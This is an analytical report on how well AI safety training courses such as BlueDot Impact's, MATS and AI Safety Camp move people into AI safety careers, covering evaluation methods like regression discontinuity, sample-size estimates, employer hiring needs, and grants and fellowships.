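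Some graduates had probably joined their employers before they took a course. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot reported having trained technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such people belong in a list of where alumni work, but a course did not help them "land" jobs they already had. The 2022 follow-up accounted for this by counting the people already in the field, but BlueDot has not published such a count for any of its later figures.

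BlueDot Impact aimed to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025, but it does not appear to have reported whether it succeeded. Although its stated mission is to build a workforce, its *About us* page does not say how many of its alumni work in AI safety. The page does list the number of people it has trained, the money it has raised and the grants it has awarded.

### Governance graduates and other providers

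For the governance courses, there are examples of graduates' later jobs but no figures for the share who go on to work in AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*, the web page for a six-hour course, includes testimonials from two governance graduates. Matthew Bradbury became a senior AI risk analyst in the British government, and Mishka Nemes advises on responsible AI and skills at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. One testimonial on the page credits a BlueDot course with helping an economist move into the government's AI directorate.

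In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact quoted a participant who said they could now hold their own in conversations with governance experts. Such accounts show that people with the right background can use the course to change direction, but not how many tried and failed. BlueDot Impact suggests research, policy jobs, further study or a personal project as next steps on its current course page, but doesn't say how many people take each.

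The alignment results are a poor substitute for data on governance graduates. Governance and other non-technical jobs in AI safety grew from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, much faster than technical jobs, so governance graduates may have had better chances of finding work in the field. Success is also harder to define for them. For example, it is unclear whether the 2022 follow-up would have counted an official who starts to spend one day a week on AI policy.

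Other providers of introductory courses have published even less. The Center for AI Safety and the organisers of AI Safety Collab report how many people took part, but neither appears to have published what share of them later worked in AI safety.

Programmes for people further along do publish rates, and they are much higher. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, reports that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) work in the field. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports 90%. These programmes select small groups of people who have usually already decided to work in the field, so their rates are weak evidence of what happens to someone after a first course.

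Fellowships are a common step between a course and a job. BlueDot says its alumni have gone on to MATS and seven other programmes, but it does not say how many alumni have done so. MATS could have supplied an independent count, because it asked the roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship about their earlier courses. But a fault in the form showed the questions about courses to applicants who had ticked "research program", and the questions about research programmes to those who had ticked courses. The answers are reliable only for applicants who had ticked both.

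MATS applicants ticked which kinds of AI safety activity they had done, with courses as one kind. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compared the number of kinds each applicant ticked with whether a research mentor had put them on a ranked list of people to take. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher total than a randomly chosen unranked one about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The total therefore barely distinguished the applicants mentors wanted. The result does not show whether taking a course helps, because someone who had only taken a course and someone who had only done a research programme both scored one.

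BlueDot could now repeat its follow-up on a more recent intake. Its June 2024 alignment course ended in October 2024, so those participants are about as far past the course as the 2022 participants were when BlueDot traced them. This time it has records of who attended and how judges rated their projects. It could report how many participants worked in AI safety before and after the course, what kind of work they do, and whether those who finished were more likely to enter the field than those who dropped out.

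## How much of the career change the courses cause

BlueDot followed up on the early 2022 alignment course and found 105 more people working in AI safety by May 2024 than at the start. Crediting the course with all 105 requires assuming that, without it, the number would not have grown in more than two years.

The World Bank's handbook on evaluating public programmes, *Impact evaluation in practice*, uses rice farming to explain why this kind of assumption usually fails. Farmers who harvested 1,000 kilograms per hectare borrow money for fertiliser through a new scheme, and their next measured harvest is 1,100 kilograms per hectare. If the rains were better the second time, the farmers would have harvested more even without the loans, so the loans added less than 100 kilograms. If there was a drought, the loans added more than 100 kilograms.

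Conditions were good for people hoping to work on AI safety between 2022 and 2024. Known AI safety organisations roughly doubled their staff, if growth was steady. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AGI then became a regular subject in the news, according to Bernardi's *How educational courses help build fields* (2024). If the participants were as young as those of 2021, many of them would have changed occupation within two years regardless of what they studied online.

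### Redirected and accelerated participants

BlueDot allowed for some of this by counting the 20 newcomers who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career as redirected by the course, and the other 85 as accelerated. Of the 324 people who weren't already in the field, 32% entered it. If all 85 would have been in the field by May 2024 anyway, the figure without the course would have been 26%.

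The figure of 20 may be too high, and BlueDot was confident only about "most" of them. A person without a career plan in January 2022 could easily have formed one after ChatGPT appeared. All 20 had applied for a course on AI alignment, so they already had some interest in the subject. A full count would subtract anyone the course put off, like the 2021 participant who finished more certain that AI safety was the wrong career. BlueDot didn't report any such people.

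The figure may also be too low. The 85 had only tentative plans, and many such plans come to nothing. Applicants also had a reason to sound committed, since the organisers used the same form to decide whom to accept. Without the course, some of the 85 would probably have ended up in other work.

BlueDot could have checked how well these stated plans predicted who entered the field. Of the 324 people, 219 did not enter, and BlueDot did not say how many of them had also planned to. If 250 of the 324 had plans, then 34% of those with plans entered the field, compared with 27% of those without, and the application form would be a poor guide to what people would do. If only 120 had plans, the rates would be 71% and 10%, and BlueDot's way of dividing the newcomers would look much more sensible.

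The evidence that the course accelerated the 85 comes from their own survey answers, and people are not good at judging this. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared trainees' opinions of an American job-training programme with estimates from a randomised experiment and found no relationship between them. Trainees' opinions did track how much their situation had changed since before the programme, as if they had made the same before-and-after comparison used in the rice scheme. Someone who took a course in 2022 and had an AI safety job by 2024 is therefore likely to give the course some credit even if it made no difference. BlueDot's graduates may be better judges than the American trainees were, but nobody has tested this.

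If some of the 85 would have got the same job in the same month without the course, it accelerated fewer people than BlueDot thinks. But BlueDot counted only people in the field by May 2024, so it left out anyone still at university who will start work earlier because of the course.

BlueDot also did not say how much sooner the 85 people entered the field. If the average was six months, that adds about 42 years of AI safety work in total, which the 20 redirected people would match in a little over two years. If the average was one month, it adds about seven years.

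### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 of the field's training programmes, including BlueDot and research fellowships such as MATS, had published about their results. None had published a comparison group or set its measures of success before an intake began. Only two gave a survey response rate, two stated the limits of their methods next to the headline figure, and one published a full cost per outcome.

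She gave BlueDot's claim about 25% of graduates as one example of a figure with no explanation. She found that the programmes that had considered the counterfactual at all had asked participants about it. BlueDot's 2022 follow-up was slightly better, because staff could also look at the original applications.

The audit covers only what programmes had made public. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded by releasing an assessment it had already used to apply for funding. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next intake.

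Thomas-Walters asks separately whether a graduate would have entered the field anyway and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Counting graduates' jobs does not distinguish between these questions. If the answer to either is yes, the graduate's new job has not made the field larger or better.

BlueDot's figure of 20 answers only the first question. If employers would have filled half of those 20 jobs with equally good people anyway, the course added ten workers to the field.

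An experiment in France shows how much the second question can matter. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme that gave job-placement help to a randomly chosen share of eligible young people in each labour market. Eight months later, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain did not last, and part of it came at the expense of eligible people who had received no help, so the programme had very little net benefit. According to J-PAL's *job placement and displacement* (2013), much of this displacement happened where competition for jobs was extreme.

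Hundreds of people apply for some AI safety jobs, so displacement is a serious possibility there too. The comparison is inexact because donors can fund more posts when there are more good researchers, and some course graduates start organisations that hire other people.

No programme in the audit had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an organisation hired a candidate it had not otherwise been considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they appoint someone, who else reached the final stage and what they would have done without the person they chose.

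### Replies to the audit

Ryan Kidd's reply, that MATS exists mainly to speed up entry, has some support from an earlier survey of its alumni. In that survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters replied that an emphasis on speed makes a comparison easier. The date of someone's first job is usually public, so a programme could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to get one.

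Checking both groups more than once would also show whether a course brings people into the field sooner or brings in people who would otherwise have done something else. If it only brings them in sooner, a larger share of accepted than rejected applicants will be in the field after one year, but the rejected applicants will have caught up after five. If it brings in people who would have done something else, the gap will remain.

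Kidd also objected that results take six to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait if AGI is close. Thomas-Walters thought the urgency was a reason to study past applicants, since doing so would not change who gets a place now.

Some better evidence may be private. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and has probably done the same for its other large grantees. It also funds BlueDot, so it may know more about the courses than the public does. Others in the discussion pointed out that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best available grants, which is different from measuring what one programme caused.

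Kidd agreed that an independent study by a capable team would be better, but doubted that enough people had the necessary expertise. That is a good reason to be cautious in judging the value of alumni's research, but a weaker objection to counting how many accepted and rejected applicants have jobs in the field, since counting them doesn't take much technical knowledge.

Another commenter argued that training programmes help employers by screening candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed and added that screening would be useful even if a programme did not affect its participants' careers. She suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without the programme. BlueDot's ratings of applications barely predicted who would produce a good project, so the applications alone would not save employers much effort. Facilitators' recommendations and the projects may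 be more useful to them.

The ML4Good organiser who expects the best three people in a group of 15 to matter more than the other 12 pointed out that a study comparing the 15th-best applicant with the 16th doesn't measure the course's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that those three are also the most likely to enter the field without help.

Thomas-Walters may be right about how often a programme changes someone's path, but that does not show how much each change is worth. Bringing one exceptional researcher into the field a year early could matter more than redirecting several average ones. She accepted that her method can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but is less suited to deciding whether a programme should exist.

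### What an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp found

AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programmes that had commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. The camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. It asked the research firm Arb Research to estimate how many new researchers it had produced. Kidd suspected that the camp did so because its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to.

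Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, traced 101 participants from three online camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. After removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted eight people (8% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

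In a survey of all the camps' participants, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. Those four are 17% of the respondents, but 1.6% of all 249 participants if the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply. Depending on the method, the camp's effect could be between 1.6% and 21%. Arb Research settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and put the cost at about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

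BlueDot's 20 redirected people are 6% of the 342 with places, which falls within Arb's range. This only weakly confirms Arb's estimate, because camp participants spent weeks doing research and Arb looked for publications, while BlueDot counted any kind of full-time AI safety work.

The assessment also had no comparison group. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp draws people already interested in the field, so even those who seemed to make a sudden move may not have needed it. Someone with no research experience before the camp might still have found another way in. A commenter on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project while also taking AGI Safety Fundamentals, then attending MATS and becoming an independent researcher. All three programmes could claim credit for that career change, and even the commenter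 would find it hard to say what would have happened without one of them.

The camp's organisers commissioned Arb's investigation and both of Arb's directors had attended a camp, so Arb was not entirely independent. Holton, who led the investigation, expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised to find several clear examples.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

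Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Suppose a provider scores applications out of 100 and accepts everyone with 60 or more. Two people who score 59 and 61 are probably about equally able and keen, but only one gets a place. If people just above the cutoff later enter the field more often than people just below it, getting a place probably caused the difference.

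This works only if small differences in score mean very little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again later. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale.

The provider first chooses a measure of success. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Staff then take the old application scores and use LinkedIn and other public sources to find out what everyone within, say, ten points of the cutoff is doing. One commenter recommended publishing the definitions in advance and having someone who does not know which applicants got in do the classifying. The provider would also need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis for this use of their data.

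An analyst next plots the share of applicants working in AI safety against their application scores. High scorers may be more likely to enter the field whether or not they take the course, so the graph may slope upwards throughout. The analyst therefore fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the accepted ones, and measures the jump between them at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 60, and the line for rejected applicants reaches 10% there while the line for accepted applicants starts at 15%, the offer of a place raised the chance of entering the field by an estimated five percentage points. The analyst then repeats the calculation with narrower and wider bands of scores, and with curves in place of straight lines, because a bend in the relationship can look like a jump when straight lines are fitted to it.

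The method has a good record elsewhere. In a Jamaican welfare programme described by the World Bank, evaluators compared families just poor enough to qualify with families just above the limit. Every family had applied, so the two groups were similarly motivated. The evaluators found that the programme raised school attendance by half a day a month. For another programme, Progresa, researchers compared the method with a randomised experiment and got similar results for most outcomes. Differences in motivation also make AI safety courses hard to evaluate, and comparing applicants with each other deals with much of that problem.

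### How many applicants a study needs

The effect of a course is likely to be a few percentage points, and it takes a lot of people to detect a difference that small. A simple comparison of two equal groups gives a rough idea of how many. Call the shares who enter the field p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

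n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the shares are 15% and 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 680 people.

| Enter the field without a place | Enter the field with a place | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |
| 10% | 13% | About 1,770 |
| 26.2% | 32.4% | About 850 |

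The last row uses BlueDot's own figures for 2022, on the assumption that the course redirected 20 people and that the other 85 would have entered the field by 2024 anyway. The organisers rejected only 108 of the 450 applicants that year, so even tracing every rejected applicant would not have given a reliable answer.

A regression discontinuity study needs more people than the figures in the table, because the analyst has to estimate two slopes as well as the jump, and can use only applicants near the cutoff. Small fellowships don't have enough applicants to do this alone. Thomas-Walters puts ARENA, a technical training programme, at 30 participants per intake. Even if all 30 were close to the cutoff, ARENA would need 23 intakes to collect 680 accepted applicants. She therefore recommends combining data from several programmes, which would give an average effect but little information about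 any one of them.

BlueDot is large enough to run the study alone. It added nearly 4,000 alumni between March and November 2026, and in April it was turning away more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy. If its other courses were about as selective, a study with 680 people on each side of the cutoff would include about one in six of those it accepted and fewer than one in six of those it rejected. BlueDot would have to wait until 2028 to see where most of these people were after 18 months, but it could start now with applicants from 2024 and early 2025.

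### Obstacles for BlueDot's courses

BlueDot has not always used a clear cutoff for admissions. In 2024, staff accepted only some of the applicants rated "neutral", and presumably chose the ones they preferred. Comparing accepted and rejected "neutral" applicants would therefore still involve some selection effect.

Weak ratings can help a study of borderline applicants. If ratings barely predict how people will do, accepted and rejected applicants should be quite similar, so the study can include people further from the cutoff. Its results are also more likely to hold for participants in general. Applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the March 2024 course and 20% of the participants whom Jones counted as strong, even though a top rating was one way to count as strong. A study of borderline applicants at BlueDot would therefore probably include some of the exceptional people whom the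 ML4Good organiser worries about missing. But the ratings may predict careers better than they predicted attendance and projects.

High acceptance rates also leave few rejected applicants to compare with participants. AIS Collab Germany accepted all but one of its applicants in summer 2024, so this method can't be used for that round. The comparison has become more feasible for BlueDot as its courses have become harder to get into.

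Rejected applicants can also read the course materials BlueDot publishes, study the same curriculum with a local group, or apply again. Suppose taking the course raises someone's chance of entering the field from 10% to 15%, but only 70% of accepted applicants take it and 20% of rejected ones find an equivalent. Then 13.5% of accepted applicants and 11% of rejected ones would enter the field, and a study would need about 2,700 people in each group to detect the difference. An analyst who knew which applicants had taken the course or an equivalent could still recover the full 5-point effect by dividing the 2.5-point gap by the 50-point difference in participation.

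Free readings also change what the study measures. If rejected applicants read the whole curriculum on their own, comparing them with participants shows what the group, the facilitator and the introductions add. A donor deciding whether to pay for more groups needs that number, but it excludes any benefit of having written the curriculum. Rejected applicants may read less of the curriculum than one would expect. A careers adviser commenting on *How educational courses help build fields* reported that most people they spoke to didn't know the readings were public.

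Some biases would make the course look better than it is. Rejection may discourage people who would have carried on if they had never applied, and the study would count their lost careers as a benefit of the course. Accepted applicants may also take jobs that near-miss applicants would have got, which the study would record as a gain in one group and a loss in the other, although the field has the same number of workers. Some advantages exist only because other people have taken the course. Kidd wrote in 2024 that MATS highly recommended AI Safety Fundamentals to its applicants, so not taking the course could hurt someone's chances even if they had learned the same material alone.

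The only published evidence about what happened to applicants BlueDot rejected is a 2024 spot check by Jones, which found a few of them in AI safety or seriously trying to enter it. They had made this progress within months and without a place on the course, as one would expect if many applicants were already on their way into the field. Jones did not report the sample size or how many had found work, so the spot check gives no rate to compare with the 32% of newcomers from 2022.

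BlueDot could better measure how much its courses change careers if it used a lottery to choose among borderline applicants in future rounds. In a discussion of the audit, one person thought it harsh to reject a strong candidate by chance. Another replied that rankings among good applicants are mostly noise and that a lottery is fair if everyone knows the rules in advance. Kidd's main practical objection, that MATS mentors insist on choosing their own fellows, does not apply to a course whose staff assign people to groups by availability.

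## What research employers need that a course does or does not supply

BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours, which is less than one working week. Participants spend about 12 of those hours in group discussions and the rest reading and writing. A ten-week research fellowship at 40 hours a week takes 400 hours. The course can therefore explain the field's main ideas, but it leaves little time to practise using them.

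BlueDot Impact promises researchers an overview of the field's open problems and help in working out which ones suit their skills, which is realistic in 30 hours. It also says that safety jobs at leading AI companies require "deep technical fluency" and strategic clarity, and that the course builds both. But someone who starts with only a rough idea of how a language model learns will not be technically fluent a week later.

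BlueDot's own staff were more cautious in October 2024. Jones reviewed that year's June alignment course, which had eight discussions and a 20-hour project, and assessed how well it gave participants context, motivation and skills. Jones found that they picked up context, meaning the field's main ideas, "very well". Most interviewees could recall the gist of the key techniques, and their exercises and projects showed the same knowledge.

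Jones rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on both motivation and skills. Some participants had not grasped how much damage a catastrophe could do, or had misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted them to work on. BlueDot had tried to teach critical thinking, clear writing and research taste (the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones). Writing was slightly better than in the March course. Research taste had also improved, but for most people only from "poor" to "okay", and few became good at it.

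Hiring managers often told BlueDot that applicants lacked these same three skills. BlueDot had considered admitting only people who already had them and focusing on context and motivation, but few applicants would have qualified.

These ratings are the impressions of BlueDot's staff. Participants marked their own comprehension exercises, and there was no test at the start to show how much they already knew. But a provider has little reason to understate its results, so the modest rating for skills is more believable than the praise for context. The current technical course may also build skills less than the 2024 course did, because the project is now a separate programme.

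### What employers say they want

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. It is undated, but it advertises AGI Strategy, so it is no older than 2025. The managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. BlueDot gives the example of a research lead who is a recognised expert and can take a study from the first question to publication.

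The managers did not require years of AI safety experience, since few people have it. They would accept someone who had a strong record in similar work elsewhere and had thought seriously about AI risk. BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers is context, which its course supplies. It also said that employers see the course as a strong signal of motivation.

This makes sense for an experienced engineer who knows little about AI safety. The course does not solve the problem of a recent graduate who has no record of independent work. BlueDot is also reporting employers' opinions of its own product, and it does not say how many employers praised it.

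*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey for 80,000 Hours of 38 people running leading organisations, reached a similar conclusion. Several respondents said that, except for technical research jobs, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give someone enough knowledge of AI to get hired, provided the person is talented or has spent one to three years building a relevant skill.

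"Several" could mean three or 15 of the 38, and the answer presents a 25-hour course and a months-long fellowship as alternatives. Even so, the exception is awkward for BlueDot, because its courses began as preparation for technical alignment research and it still recommends the technical course to people who want to do that work.

The 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025 help explain the exception. The interviewees, mostly in technical AI safety, described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Researchers with good taste can choose a promising question, keep the project to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Jones thought most participants had brought this skill only to "okay".

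Employers also want evidence that a course can't easily produce. They rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as MATS put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A course facilitator who has spent 12 hours on video calls with eight people knows much less about each of them than a fellowship mentor would.

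MATS described its findings as a synthesis of impressions and gave few counts. It also runs a fellowship, so it benefits if employers value fellowships. But its account fits both Jones's ratings and the exception in the 80,000 Hours survey, and BlueDot had no reason to want either result.

Some safety jobs at AI companies involve little research. In these jobs, engineers build safety techniques into commercial products, and the techniques have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, companies fill these jobs mainly from their existing engineering staff, because people can't learn the work outside the companies. A short course might well give an engineer already at one of these companies the knowledge of AI safety they lack.

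### Whether junior researchers are scarce

The forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 suggests junior researchers are not scarce. If 80% of 2,000 fellows wanted new jobs in the field, they would need 1,600 posts in a year. Known AI safety organisations added only about 700 full-time staff between 2022 and September 2025. Both figures are rough.

On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. About four of them (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years.

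The 6% is a minimum, because a role counted as accessible only if its title included a word such as "junior" or "intern", or its description required no more than two years' experience. About half the roles had neither a senior title nor a sign that beginners could apply, and some of those may have been suitable. The count also covers only organisations whose job listings a program could read. The share at Anthropic was similar, although most of its vacancies are not safety jobs.

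Employers still hire junior researchers. The technical organisations MATS interviewed strongly preferred "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. More than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's fellowship programme later joined the company full-time. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It supported about 100 fellows twice a year before deciding to expand, and now runs three fellowships a year.

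If organisations lack supervisors, training fewer juniors now will leave them with fewer supervisors later. Good applicants can also be scarce. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that some vacancies attract hundreds of people, only a few of whom have what the employer wants, and that those few often get several offers. The second-best candidate can be much weaker than the best, so a strong newcomer is less likely to just take a job from someone equally good.

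Both sides can be right, because "researcher" covers people at very different levels. Many people want a first research job, but few can already work without supervision. Teaching more beginners increases the number of job seekers at once, but it increases the number of independent researchers only if someone then gives those beginners months of supervised practice.

AI is likely to make this harder. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took over more coding and routine experiments. Senior engineers already got more from AI tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. The interviews are a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since, so juniors who can only carry out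 other people's ideas may lose their advantage sooner than employers expected.

### From a course to a research job

A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* described a common route for beginners, who take an introductory course and then apply for a paid fellowship, probably without success. They then do an unpaid, part-time research project with a mentor and apply for the paid fellowships again. Many are also studying for a degree, which gives them another way to get research experience.

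BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* fits between the course and the mentored project. BlueDot now advertises it as 25 hours of work, down from 30, ending in a published article. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and fixed faults in software that interpretability researchers use. Applicants who want to do a technical project must already be comfortable with coding.

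The sprint offers more supervision than the course, but still not much. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*, a guide to the paid role, describes four weekly sessions, with about four hours of individual support for the group around each one. In a group of eight, each person gets about two hours over the whole sprint. An expert can steer someone away from a bad idea in that time, but will struggle to learn enough about them to write the detailed reference that employers told MATS they wanted.

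A small grant can pay for the computing a project needs. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* asked applicants for a project idea, some first experiments and a rough cost. Applicants could run smaller tests on free hardware while they waited for a decision.

Much of the route is open to people who cannot move, but the later steps take more time:

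| Step | Time | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | Online | None |
| Project Sprint | 25 hours over 4 weekly sessions | Online | None, but grants can cover computing |
| SPAR, a mentored research programme | 5–20 hours a week for 3 months | Online | None |
| AIAF Fellowship | 8 weeks, full-time | Online, with a closing event in Los Angeles | $12,000 |
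| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | Berkeley, London or online, depending on the mentor | $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel |

The terms for SPAR come from a 2025 listing, *Mentor*, those for the remote AIAF Fellowship from AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026*, and those for MATS from its call for applications. Someone with a job could do the course, the sprint and probably SPAR in their spare time. AIAF fellows can stay at home but have to leave or suspend any other full-time work.

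AI companies have also begun to offer a remote option. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, and a listing for it, *Safety Fellowship*, gives the location as "Remote or Berkeley". Remote fellows may still be at a disadvantage if colleagues' recommendations matter as much as MATS found, because they have fewer chance meetings with people who might recommend them.

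For most people the hard part is getting into a fellowship. Pivotal Research, which runs one, accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a single application to MATS, almost as long as a participant spends on a whole BlueDot project. The general form took four hours, applications to particular mentors took 13, and a coding test and a work test took the other five. yeedrag also had to provide two references, and didn't get a place.

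Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers, according to Coefficient Giving. A grant from Coefficient Giving gave her the time and money to learn how to do research by letting her leave her job and paying for a master's degree. She then moved into AI safety research.

### What BlueDot has added to the courses

BlueDot Impact wrote in a 2026 job advertisement that "training alone isn't enough". It has accordingly expanded its support for individuals, mostly since 2025, though the oldest scheme began earlier.

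That scheme, Rapid Grants, dates from April 2024. It was limited to current participants and facilitators and typically did not pay for their time, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. After the first 77 awards, BlueDot Impact raised the maximum to $10,000 and began funding events and other work, because some of the grants it thought most valuable had not been for computing. The maximum is now $20,000, and grants can cover time and living costs.

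Small grants remove an obstacle for people who cannot afford to work unpaid. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* reports 1,362 awards totaling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each, with decisions in about five days. The average award would pay for a few weeks of full-time work in many places, and longer where living costs are low. Anyone can apply, but participants and other active members of the community are more likely to succeed.

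BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers people who are ready to leave their jobs $20,000 to $200,000, regular advice and some introductions. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, report their progress every week, and show that they have already started, for example through research, writing or policy work. BlueDot had made 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total, an average of about $63,000.

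Transition grants account for 6% of BlueDot's grants and about 45% of the money, according to the totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, which also lists funding for journalists and new organisations. Even if every recipient of a transition grant had taken a course, fewer than one alumnus in 100 would have received one. Recipients don't have to be alumni, so the share may be lower.

BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia. People in Moscow or Bengaluru can still study online, but they cannot use a BlueDot grant to buy computing time or leave a job.

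BlueDot also rarely pays for a master's degree or doctorate, because it thinks most people have more direct ways into the work. That may be right for an experienced engineer, but it is less obvious for someone who needs research taste, since a doctorate is one of the few ways to get years of supervised research. In March 2024, PhD students were the group most likely to produce a high-quality project on BlueDot's course.

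BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, an early description of the transition grants, said the field's biggest bottleneck was "getting the right people to go all-in". MATS's interviewees instead described a shortage of senior people to supervise those who had already committed. A grant gives someone time to produce good work but does not provide a supervisor, and BlueDot promises introductions only where it can help.

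BlueDot Impact's in-person programmes may do more about this. *Programs* lists the Deep Field Fellowship, eight full-time weeks in San Francisco from 1 February to 26 March 2027, for people who have decided to work on making AI go well. BlueDot covers flights, housing and food, and promises "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks". Participants should meet far more people in the field than they would on video calls. But they need to be able to travel to the United States and leave work and family for two months, so the fellowship cannot serve everyone an online course reaches.

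BlueDot also lists a bootcamp in AI security and runs Incubator Week, in which people try starting an organisation with a friend or colleague, with up to $200,000 available. New organisations could ease the shortage of jobs. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by someone who had recently founded one, argued that existing organisations were growing too slowly to use the available talent. But a new research organisation also needs experienced people, and in its early years it may compete with existing ones for supervisors.

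### Careers in AI governance

Governance employers told MATS that candidates mainly lacked policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. MATS interviewed fewer of these employers, so the evidence here is weaker. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

A 40-hour course can teach those facts, but it is much worse at teaching when to push a proposal, how to work with people from an opposing party or how to get something through a bureaucracy. MATS's interviewees thought people learn these things by working in or alongside government. They recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more valuable than a policy project done alone.

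Barnes reported that one to three years of experience is plenty for someone to start making a difference in AI policy. That experience can include legal work, building relationships and responding to public consultations, some of which people can do without relocating. A civil servant who takes the governance course may therefore already have the part that is hardest to teach, which a programmer on the same course will still lack.

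The 80,000 Hours survey also gives a good reason to run these courses worldwide. Mandarin speakers and European citizens with knowledge of AI were among the people employers found hardest to hire, and an online course can reach both groups where they live. In June 2024, however, some participants and a facilitator found BlueDot's governance session too centred on the United States, and the current course still takes many of its examples from there. Barnes also stressed that meeting people matters especially in Washington, and this favours applicants who live nearby.

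Fellowships offer supervised practice in governance research as well as technical research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a programme that ran from January to April, in which each fellow worked on a research project with expert guidance. Some fellows came from other disciplines and chose subjects entirely new to them. Someone could use a BlueDot course to find a question for such a fellowship, but they would still need to write well, because governance staff spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-specialists.

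### Operations and other work outside research

Employers find it harder to hire people to run organisations than the number of applicants suggests. In the 80,000 Hours survey, good chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to hire. The organisations MATS interviewed also reported growing demand for "Amplifiers", who manage projects and help researchers' work have an effect. Kidd has written that a lack of strong founders, grantmakers and field-builders is holding back the growth of AI safety.

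A course is useful preparation for these jobs because experienced managers often lack only knowledge of AI safety. Barnes's respondents suggested getting operations experience at a start-up, where someone would learn to manage people and money but not learn about AI safety. A 25-hour course could then teach them enough about it for many positions.

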